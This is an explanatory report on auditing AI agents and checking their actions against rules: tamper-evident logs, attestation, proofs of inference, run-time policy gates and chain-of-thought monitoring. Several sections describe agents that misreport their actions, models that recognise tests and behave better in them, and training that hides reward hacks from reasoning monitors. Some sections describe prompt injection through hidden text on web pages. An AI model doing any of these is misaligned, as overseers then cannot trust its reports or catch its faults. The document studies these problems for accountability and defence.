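*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) addresses a different gap in the evidence. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live, which instructions it had and who approved it, but the answers are scattered across emails and several software tools.

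Their design has three layers. The first captures events from training, testing and deployment software, together with human decisions such as approvals and exceptions to the rules. The second stores the events in an append-only log, and the third lets auditors verify and search it. For companies that can't share their logs, they suggest publishing signed references with a few harmless details, such as the model version, so that an auditor can still link one company's events to another's.

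The team also wrote a small open-source Python library. Developers can attach it to a training script or a web service, and managers can record approvals from the command line. Each event goes into a text file with a SHA-256 hash of its content and the previous hash. The first event uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verifier recomputes the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is.

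Recomputing a bare hash chain doesn't reveal truncation, though Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log. If someone deleted the last fifty lines of the file, the verifier would find no mismatch and would report fewer events, which an auditor would notice only if they knew how many to expect. Anyone who can write to the file can also recompute the whole chain, because it uses no key. The paper recommends signatures and outside timestamping for stronger protection, but its prototype has neither, so the prototype would be at level 2 on Nian and colleagues' scale.

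The paper calls the overhead modest but doesn't measure it. It warns that a busy system could produce millions of records, which auditors would need software to search.

For agents, the trail's main limitation is which events it records. In the flight example, it might show that the agency switched models the day before the purchase and who approved the change. The library can also log hashes of model requests and responses, but the design has no events for tool calls or delegation, so the trail wouldn't show what the agent ordered. The trail would usefully supplement a record of the agent's actions but can't replace one.

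### False and missing records

These methods protect a record only after someone has written it. Suppose the agency's software drops the €300 rule from the user's request as it arrives, logs the shortened version, signs it and registers it within a second. The hash, signature and receipt are all valid, but the record is false. A receipt might even make matters worse, because people may take it as a sign that the content is true.

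Earlier research on secure logs mostly avoided this problem. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the parties who supply the events are trustworthy, and that the keeper of the log may turn dishonest at some unknown time. These assumptions don't cover an agency that lies from the start, or one whose agent writes its own records and misreports what it did.

In the SCITT standard, Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't stop dishonest companies, but argue that it holds them accountable because a company can't later withdraw or hide a statement it registered. This helps only if someone can show that the statement was false.

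Kühlewind and Birkholz only partly trust the store that holds the agent's records, so they propose comparing those records with ones that services keep independently. In the flight example, the agency's false record of the request would contradict the record from the user's agent, which includes the €300 rule. If the agency had never recorded its order to the airline, the airline's record of the ticket would still refer to that order, so an auditor would notice that the agency's record was missing.

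A contradiction shows that one of the records is wrong but not which one. The user's agent might have added the €300 rule to its own record afterwards. Each company could prevent this dispute by returning a signed hash of every request it received. The user's agent could then prove exactly what the agency had received.

The architecture also lets each agent send its records to the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already have. The airline would then hold a copy of the agency's records from before the dispute, and the agency couldn't change that copy in June. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this requires more trust in the companies than an independent store would.

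An airline could go further and refuse any order without a receipt. Browsers such as Chrome already do something similar when they reject a website's certificate because it isn't in a public log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. Under the airline's rule, an agent couldn't complete a purchase without a record. The record could still be false, though, and the airline would lose sales unless its competitors also required receipts.

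Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their architecture does not solve. The first is a service that refuses to record what happened. If the airline kept no record of the order, the auditor would have only the agency's account of what it ordered. The second is collusion between all the operators, who could agree on a false story and register it in time. One company might run the user's agent, the booking site and the log, which would make this easier. Independent companies can also lose the same event by accident if they share faulty logging software. The third is model alignment, since accurate records of a purchase don't ensure that the agent pursues the user's goals.

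For an agent that works only on its operator's computer, Zhang suggests checking the agent's account against the operating system's trace of which files it opened and which programs it started. A single edit might appear in that trace as thousands of small operations, and matching them to the agent's stated actions is an open research problem. Where no independent trace exists, the auditor has to rely on the recording software and needs evidence, known as attestation, that the operator was running an unmodified version.

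## How can an outsider know which model and software were running?

An intact record can still come from a different model, prompt or configuration than the one a company tested or promised. Suppose the airline in the flight example tested its agent in March and switched to a compressed version of the model in May to save money. Its signed records might still contain the old model's name.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. It also describes a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely next token and caused some replies to English prompts to contain Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was an accident, so even an honest operator can be wrong about what it is running.

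### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, a machine produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded, and someone else compares that evidence with known good values. The IETF published a common vocabulary for this as RFC 9334, an informational document. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. In the flight example, the airline's server would be the attester, an independent security firm could be the verifier, and the booking agency or a later auditor would be the relying party. The process might work as follows:

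1. The chip manufacturer builds a signing key into the server's hardware and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes the agent's software, its system prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training). Each layer measures the next one before starting it, and no layer can change its own measurement.
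3. The verifier sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the hashes. This prevents the airline from reusing evidence from an earlier day.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of approved versions.
5. The verifier signs a result, and the relying party judges it by its own policy.

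The airline can collect this result once and show it to all its partners, like a passport. Or it can send the evidence to the booking agency, which forwards it to a verifier, as an employer runs a background check. The background check lets the agency choose the verifier, but it can reveal details of the airline's systems to the agency.

A match means little unless the reference value comes from someone the relying party trusts.

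| What the server measures | Who could supply the reference value | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Their manufacturers | An altered system that could interfere with the agent |
| Agent and recorder software | The agent's developer | A recorder that someone has changed to omit price rules |
| System prompt and settings | An auditor who reviewed them | A new instruction to favour business class |
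| Model weights | The model's developer | A different or compressed model |

If the airline supplies the reference value for its own system prompt, a match shows only that the airline used the prompt it registered, which could already favour business class.

### What an attested record of the ticket sale would prove

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow an action record to carry attestation evidence, a verifier's result, or a reference to either. To link the record to the evidence, the recorder can create a signing key inside the measured environment and include the public key in the evidence. Every record signed with that key then comes from software whose hashes the verifier has checked.

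For `act-2`, the record of the €2,140 ticket, this would show that approved versions of the agent, prompt and model were loaded on the machine that signed it. The recorder is part of the measured software, so the airline couldn't have secretly modified it to delete a price rule from the incoming order. If the record shows an order without a price rule, the auditor has good reason to believe the order arrived that way. A transparency receipt alone can't provide this assurance.

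The evidence still has gaps. Measurement usually happens when software loads, so it can miss an attack that later changes the running program. The airline could also run an unapproved agent on another server. That agent's records would lack valid evidence, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want the audit trail to be able to record that absence.

Verification is harder when a company doesn't run its own model, and many companies don't. If the airline's agent sends its requests to a developer's online service, the airline's server can attest to the software that sent each request but not to the model that answered, so the developer would have to supply its own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues designed their conversation format to fit inside RFC 9334 evidence, but Kühlewind and Birkholz still list as future work a common way to attach such evidence to audit records.

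### Confidential computing and physical attacks

Attestation for AI often relies on confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Server processors from Intel and AMD offer this, and Nvidia added it to its AI chips with the H100. The AI chip signs evidence about its own state, so a verifier can check it together with the processor. Developers also want this protection because it lets them place secret weights on someone else's machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs outlined a scheme in June 2025 in which a server receives decryption keys only if the measurements from every stage of its start-up match. They described it as an early sketch.

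The main weakness is physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign attestation evidence on Intel processors. With those keys, an attacker can produce valid-looking evidence for software that never ran in the protected area. The researchers also used the keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing. noze notes that Nvidia's description of the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

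This exclusion is reasonable if the threat is a remote intruder, but in an audit the suspect may own the machine. Evidence from a server in an independent company's data centre is stronger than evidence from the airline's own server room, because the airline would need that company's help to attack the hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights $W$. For a prompt $x$ and a random seed $r$, it then proves that the output $y$ satisfies

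$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $F$ is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

These proofs used to be far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had estimated that zkLLM would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate was too high because it multiplied the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, although a single proof can cover many tokens.

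Newer systems handle larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof takes up 135 mebibytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for a 4,096-token request cost about 6.4 cents, which is cheap for a dispute over a €2,140 ticket. The airline could also wait for a complaint before proving anything, if it had kept the inputs and the seed.

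Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who alters the reply. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

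Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, lists several of FlashProve's limits. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short, which could turn an agent's "buy the ticket if the user approves" into "buy the ticket". *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up aimed at commercial services, has verified a full reply with hidden reasoning, but from a small model.

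Sable and FlashProve replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. On a standard text collection, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Task scores can differ much less. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the airline would have to test and deploy the whole-number version from the start, because it couldn't use these systems to prove afterwards what its ordinary model had produced.

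### Why recomputed outputs differ

An auditor with the weights could run the model again on the same input and compare the results, but these often differ even when the operator is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

The order in which a language model's calculations add numbers depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server processes together, and a different order can change the rounded result. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same operation yields 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the replies diverge from there. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one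 prompt produced 80 different replies, although the model always chose its most likely token.

### Statistical checks that tolerate rounding

TOPLOC compares values from inside the model instead of the final text. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least, and encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial. The checker runs the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the values. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ in exponent (roughly, order of magnitude) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

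Ong and colleagues found no errors in their tests. Changing the GPU or software produced at most 28 mismatches, while a different model produced at least 125. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. They expect smaller changes to the prompt to be harder to detect. 8-bit arithmetic was also hard to distinguish from the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious gap for agents. TOPLOC shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. The airline could write "issue the next available ticket" by hand, run those words through the approved model and get a valid fingerprint.

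Their method, Token-DiFR, addresses this by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. If $t$ is the provider's token and $\hat{t}$ is the one the checker would have chosen, the score is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the random number the seed assigns to it, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much randomness counts. The mismatch score is zero if the tokens match, as more than 98% do in honest runs, and it grows as the provider's token becomes harder to explain by rounding.

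With a false alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and on one model it couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature when the GPUs differed. An agent's order for a ticket may contain only a few dozen tokens, so the check could be inconclusive for a single purchase. The check also requires the model's weights, so users can check open models themselves but would need the developer or a trusted auditor to check a closed one.

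Some designs reduce the checker's work. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds 0.97% to the provider's running time on LLaMA2, and that checking takes 0.12% of that time and needs no GPU.

Any tolerance for rounding also gives a dishonest provider some room to hide changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary. In Cankaya's tests on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs matched exactly if they used the same GPU type, weights, software versions, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and division of work between GPUs. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. If an audit record included all five details, a checker could demand an exact match.

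Auditors can also check a random sample. If a provider misreports a share $p$ of its outputs, the chance of catching at least one false report in $k$ samples is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of outputs are misreported, checking 3,200 randomly sampled outputs gives an auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. This deters habitual cheating, but for a disputed ticket the auditor has to check the session that produced it.

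| Method | Extra work for the provider | What the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Suitable hardware | Signed evidence and reference values | Forgery with keys taken from the hardware |
| Sable | 41–50 times the normal computing time | Proof and commitment | Differences between the whole-number version and the original |
| FlashProve | 70–95 times | Proof and commitment | By default, every token but one |
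| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Weights and fingerprint | Text that the model didn't write |
| Token-DiFR | Sharing the seed | Weights and seed | Subtle changes in short outputs |
| Exact recomputation | Logging the configuration | Weights and configuration | Changes that don't affect the numbers |

### An approved model can still buy the wrong ticket

Proving that the right model ran doesn't show that it behaved well. Suppose the booking agency proves that its agent was running the approved model and software when it dropped the €300 rule. That would rule out a secret change, but the fault would then lie in the version the agency had approved. Perhaps nobody had tested what that version did when a fare expired during checkout.

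Much of an agent's behaviour also depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models cover only the computation of a single model call, so a provider that also runs the agent's tools could invent their results. The agency could falsely tell its agent that no economy seats were left, and the proof of the model's response would still be valid. Hidden instructions on a fare page would not change the attestation evidence either, because it covers the installed software but not the web pages that software reads later.

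A signature from the source of each input would help. If the airline signed its list of available fares, the auditor could compare that list with what the agency's agent received and find the missing economy seats.

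## How can recorded behaviour be checked against rules?

Software can check an agent's conduct against a rule if the rule refers only to things in the audit record. Nian and colleagues call such a rule a structural policy. One of their examples requires a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. Another forbids outside network calls after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless the data has been sanitised first. The user in the flight example might similarly require approval before the agent buys a non-refundable fare.

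### Complied, violated or undecidable

Checking a policy $\pi$ against an audit record $\mathcal{L}$ has three possible outcomes:

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) \in \{\text{comply},\ \text{violate},\ \bot\}$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for "undecidable", meaning the record lacks information the check needs. Even a more skilled auditor could not reach a verdict from the same record.

Under the fare rule, a purchase $p$ complies if the fare is refundable, written $R(p)$, or if the user approved that fare before the agent bought it. With $t_a$ for the time of an approval and $t_p$ for the time of the purchase, the condition is

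$$R(p)\ \lor\ \exists a:\ \big(a \text{ approves } p\ \land\ t_a < t_p\big)$$

The check therefore needs the refund terms, the fare that the user approved, and the order of the two events.

| Fare bought at 10:04:12 | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | The user approved this fare at 10:04:05 | Complied |
| Non-refundable | The user approved this fare at 10:06:00 | Violated |
| Non-refundable | None, in a log that captures every approval | Violated |
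| Non-refundable | The format has no place for approvals | Undecidable |
| Refund terms missing | None, in a log that captures every approval | Undecidable |
| Refundable | The format has no place for approvals | Complied |

The third verdict holds only if the log really does capture every approval. Otherwise the same record is undecidable.

### How one missing field disables a whole class of rules

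Nian and colleagues prove a short result about missing fields. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a policy needs, and $\widehat{F}(\mathcal{L})$ the set of fields that the record contains for all the relevant steps. They define a policy as decidable only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \widehat{F}(\mathcal{L})$$

If even one needed field is missing from the record, the condition fails and the outcome is $\bot$. This is admittedly not a deep result, but it means that a company can't make up for a missing field by logging more events. If the agency's format has no place for approvals, a log of a million bookings can't show that the user approved a non-refundable fare. Nor can it be used to check other rules that depend on approval, such as those about fares above €300, changes of passenger or the use of a new card.

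The result is slightly too strong, as the last row of the table shows. A refundable ticket complies with the fare rule whether or not the user approved it, so the missing field doesn't matter. The proof treats every field that a rule mentions as necessary, but some fields matter only when others have certain values. More accurately, a missing field makes a rule undecidable wherever that field could change the outcome. For the fare rule, that means every non-refundable ticket, the kind customers are most likely to dispute.

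Nian and colleagues measure policy checkability as the share of policies that can be decided from the record. An operator could raise this share by dropping the rules that are hardest to check, and a system with no rules scores 1 by convention. An auditor should therefore settle the list of rules before looking at the score. The list also helps in designing the record format, since each rule determines which fields the format must have. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample layout omits the outcome of a tool call, so the fare rule would be undecidable unless the refund terms appeared in another record.

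### Checks before, during and after a run

A company can check an agent's code and settings before deployment, check each action as the agent attempts it, or check the record afterwards. Nian and colleagues call these approaches detect, enforce and recover, and argue that an auditable system needs all three.

Before deployment, a scan of the agency's code could reveal that its purchase tool has no approval step, but not what the agent later bought. During the run, a gate in front of the purchase tool could hold the order until the user answered, and record both the question and the answer. But the gate may be able to identify only the agent that made the call, not who delegated the task to it. Afterwards, an auditor can combine the records of all three companies, but can't recover a field that none of them recorded.

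Unlike an auditor, a gate also has to decide immediately. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes the component that decides, called a policy decision point. It receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the target and a few counts of recent calls, and returns either ALLOW or DENY. It cannot return "undecidable", so the operator has to choose a default for missing information. If the airline's offer omits the refund terms, denying the purchase protects the user but may block a good ticket. Allowing it would let any seller avoid the rule by leaving the terms out. The gate should at least log why it denied a call, because an auditor needs to distinguish a missing field from a user's refusal.

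Simple gates check only whether the agent may use a tool. The agency's agent must be able to buy tickets, so a simple gate would let the business-class ticket through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that lists of permitted tools are necessary but insufficient, because the harm often comes from the arguments passed to a tool. It proposes sending the tool name and arguments to a general rule engine such as OPA or Cedar. A limit on the price argument would stop the €2,140 ticket, but the fare rule also concerns the order of steps, so the gate has to track whether an approval came first. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares a plain list of tools with a list that adds argument limits and one that adds a required order of calls.

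### What 617 security findings measure

Nian and colleagues' evidence for checks before deployment comes from Agent Audit, a scanner that some of them built. It traces data through an agent's code to the agent's tools and looks for exposed passwords and unsafe settings. They cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It produced 617 findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

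These findings measure security. A tool that runs any command the model writes is dangerous even if it logs every command perfectly, and a secure tool may keep no log. Nian and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a system with unvalidated inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible for some flaws, such as one that lets an attacker overwrite the log, but much less plausible for the others. The scan did not test whether an auditor could tell from the projects' records if any particular rule had been followed.

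The number of real flaws is also uncertain. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. A later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and classified 615 of its 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these flagged privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives to extensions. The same rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a good reason not to treat all 617 findings as confirmed flaws.

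*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) directly measures audit features in agent harnesses, the software that surrounds models and turns them into agents. Of the projects surveyed, 40% kept no explicit trail of security events, only 20% kept structured logs with details such as times and user identities, and 5% had a tamper-evident trail. These figures support Nian and colleagues' claim about poor auditability better than their own scan does. However, even a structured log may lack the field a given rule needs.

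### The Aegis gate

For checks during a run, the evidence is Aegis, the signing firewall mentioned earlier. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe how it handles a tool call:

1. It pauses the call and extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database attacks, hidden instructions to the model and requests for password files.
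3. It checks the call against the operator's own policies.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set its developers compiled. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which one of the patterns treats as a sign of an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

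A curated test like this can show that a gate works as designed and recognises the techniques in the test, but not what share of real attacks it would stop. Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from documented techniques, many of which the gate's patterns cover, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a gate that missed 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48.

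Two other systems show how much results depend on the choice of test. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 95.0% accuracy for a similar gate on its developers' own 300 scenarios, and 97.0% after they loaded four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the pattern filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. The filters and tests differ, so Aegis wouldn't necessarily do as badly, but patterns can miss most of a test set that they don't fit.

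The gate's 1.2% false alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If one call in a thousand were an attack and the gate caught every attack, 100,000 calls would produce 100 correct alarms and about 1,200 false ones. About twelve in thirteen alarms would be false, which would tire reviewers much as constant approval requests tire users.

None of the built-in patterns would stop the business-class ticket, because an expensive fare doesn't look like an attack. The agency could add a policy that flags non-refundable purchases, but Aegis's policies describe the contents of a single call, so they can't check whether an approval came earlier. The agency could instead hold every such purchase for review, but the reviewer would be someone on the agency's staff, and the rule requires the user's approval.

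### Writing the fare rule in AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for rules that an agent's software enforces as it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed each rule to have a triggering event, conditions to check and an action to take. The fare rule might look like this:

```
rule @approve_non_refundable
trigger
    BuyTicket
check
    !is_refundable
    !user_approved_fare
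enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule runs just before the agent buys a ticket. The exclamation marks mean "not", and the rule takes effect only if all the conditions are true. If the ticket is non-refundable and the user hasn't approved the fare, the software pauses and asks the user. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan.

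The rule is easy to read because the difficult parts are in two Python functions, `is_refundable` and `user_approved_fare`, which a developer or a model has to write. These functions receive the user's request and the steps so far, so they can look for an earlier approval, which an Aegis policy can't do. But they return only true or false, so whoever writes `is_refundable` must decide what it returns if the airline gives no refund terms. False would be safer, because the software would then ask the user.

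Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. For the coding agent, they report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure is 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw under test. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

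With the rules switched on, the household robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks in the test, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The cars obeyed the law in every test scenario. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results have the same weakness as the Aegis results.

OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules from examples. For the household robot, 95.56% of the tasks its rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous tasks. The rules for cars worked in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but a person should still test any model-written rule on cases it ought to stop.

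AgentSpec is less useful for checks after the event. Nian and colleagues note that it keeps the agent's steps in memory and saves no lasting audit record. If the user complained in June, the agency would need another system to show that the rule had been active on 28 May.

### Run-time checks from 2026

Some newer systems save evidence of each decision. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification from APort Technologies for checking each tool call against a written policy before the call runs and producing a signed record of the decision. The median time over 1,000 decisions was 53 milliseconds, slower than Aegis.

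Agent-Sentry compares an agent's actions with those in earlier, legitimate runs. It combines a classifier for sequences of actions with fixed rules for sensitive values, and has a language model review only the ambiguous cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

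Aegis's 1.2% false-alarm rate is per call, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.9% of harmless runs that Agent-Sentry blocks. If Aegis's false alarms were independent, an agent that made ten calls would have an 11% chance of at least one. For auditing, Agent-Sentry's main weakness is that it checks whether behaviour is unusual, not whether it is forbidden. If the agency's agent had routinely dropped price rules in the past, dropping the €300 rule would look normal.

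These results all come from tests. Formal verification would instead prove that no sequence of calls can get a non-refundable purchase past the gate without an earlier approval. This is realistic for a small rule checker, because the checker is ordinary software and the proof can allow for any request the model might make. The proof would still have to assume that the airline describes its fares correctly and that every purchase goes through the gate. Aegis, for example, does not protect against calls that bypass its software.

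### Rules that no field settles

Many important rules are not structural. For instance, no field in a log can settle whether an agent acted in the user's interest. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. Software can search for names and account numbers, but a customer's job, town and illness may together identify them even when no name or account number appears. Nian and colleagues leave open which rules of this kind a machine could decide.

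A company can replace such a rule with a structural one that approximates it. For the flight, it might require the agent to buy the cheapest offer that met the user's conditions. The record would then have to include every offer the agent saw, not just the one it bought. This would expose an agent that favoured a seller for its commission. But the cheapest flight may have a nine-hour stopover, so an agent could obey the substitute rule and still serve the user badly.

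A language model can also read the transcript and judge it, but published accuracy figures often cover a whole system and not just the judge. AgentTrust applies 170 rules first and consults a model only in ambiguous cases. Its 95.0% accuracy came with a median delay of a few milliseconds, too short for a typical call to a large model, so the figure must mostly reflect the rules. The same rules rated the level of risk correctly in only 73.7% of scenarios. Agent-Sentry's results also combine rules, a classifier and a model, so they don't give the accuracy of its model reviewer alone.

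To measure a judge properly, researchers would have people label a set of transcripts, then report separately how many violations the judge misses and how many compliant runs it flags. The judge can't be more accurate than the labels, and people may disagree about whether an agent followed a rule like "act in the user's interest". For example, some travellers would accept a long stopover to save €40 and others wouldn't.

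A model that judges transcripts shares some of the agent's weaknesses. Hidden text on a fare page could mislead both the agent that buys the ticket and the judge that reads the transcript. The judge's verdict is therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read than for deciding a refund. The judge should cite the records it relied on and be able to return "undecidable", since a forced choice would hide gaps in the record.

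### Agents that recognise a test

Pre-deployment testing relies on an agent behaving the same way in use as it did in the test. A capable model may detect signs of a test, such as an invented airline or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule, and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers now look for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

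A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If an agent breaks a rule at rate $v$ in ordinary use, recognises a share $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tests will show a violation rate of

$$(1-r)\,v$$

An agent that breaks the fare rule in 5% of real bookings, but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in those, would break it in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

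Audit records help here because they cover real purchases. If the agency applies the same structural rule to test runs and real bookings, it can compare the two violation rates. A large difference would be a warning that the agent behaves differently when tested, although real bookings might also be harder. The agency could also build tests from old bookings, using real fares and customer messages, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither method works for rare and serious violations, because there may be too few real cases to compare.

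### Is written reasoning evidence of intent?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can suggest why an agent broke a rule. An entry such as "fare gone, the user won't notice, take the next one" would look much worse for the agency than a record showing only an expired fare and a careless order. But the written reasoning may be incomplete or wrong about what led to the purchase.

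Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading an AI's chain of thought is a promising way to catch an intent to misbehave. They warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be easily lost, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on newer research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

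Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. To estimate the effect of training directly on this reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

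Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end of the run, so an admission remains useful evidence. The absence of one, however, is weaker evidence that a solution is honest than it was at the start. Suppose that 10% of solutions are hacks and that honest solutions never mention hacking. A solution whose reasoning didn't mention a hack would have had a 1.2% chance of being one at the start of training and a 3.9% chance by the end.

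There is often little reasoning to read, because developers withhold it or the model writes less of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

In the flight example, the ticket's terms and the missing approval are enough for the auditor to establish that the agency's agent broke the fare rule, even without the agent's reasoning. The reasoning could help explain the violation, but only if the agency keeps it and doesn't train its agents to write explanations that sound more innocent.

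## How can a failure be traced to one agent or one step?

The question "who did it?" can mean who executed the action, whose error changed the outcome, or who ought to answer for the harm. In the flight example, the airline's agent executed the purchase when it issued the €2,140 ticket, but it only filled the order it had received. The agency's agent made the error when it wrote that order and left out the €300 rule. Which company has to answer for the harm depends on the law.

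Execution is usually the easiest to establish, because the service that carried out the action can log it. Causation is harder, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) notes that although research on delegation covers who had permission to act, tracing who caused an outcome across several agents is still largely an open problem.

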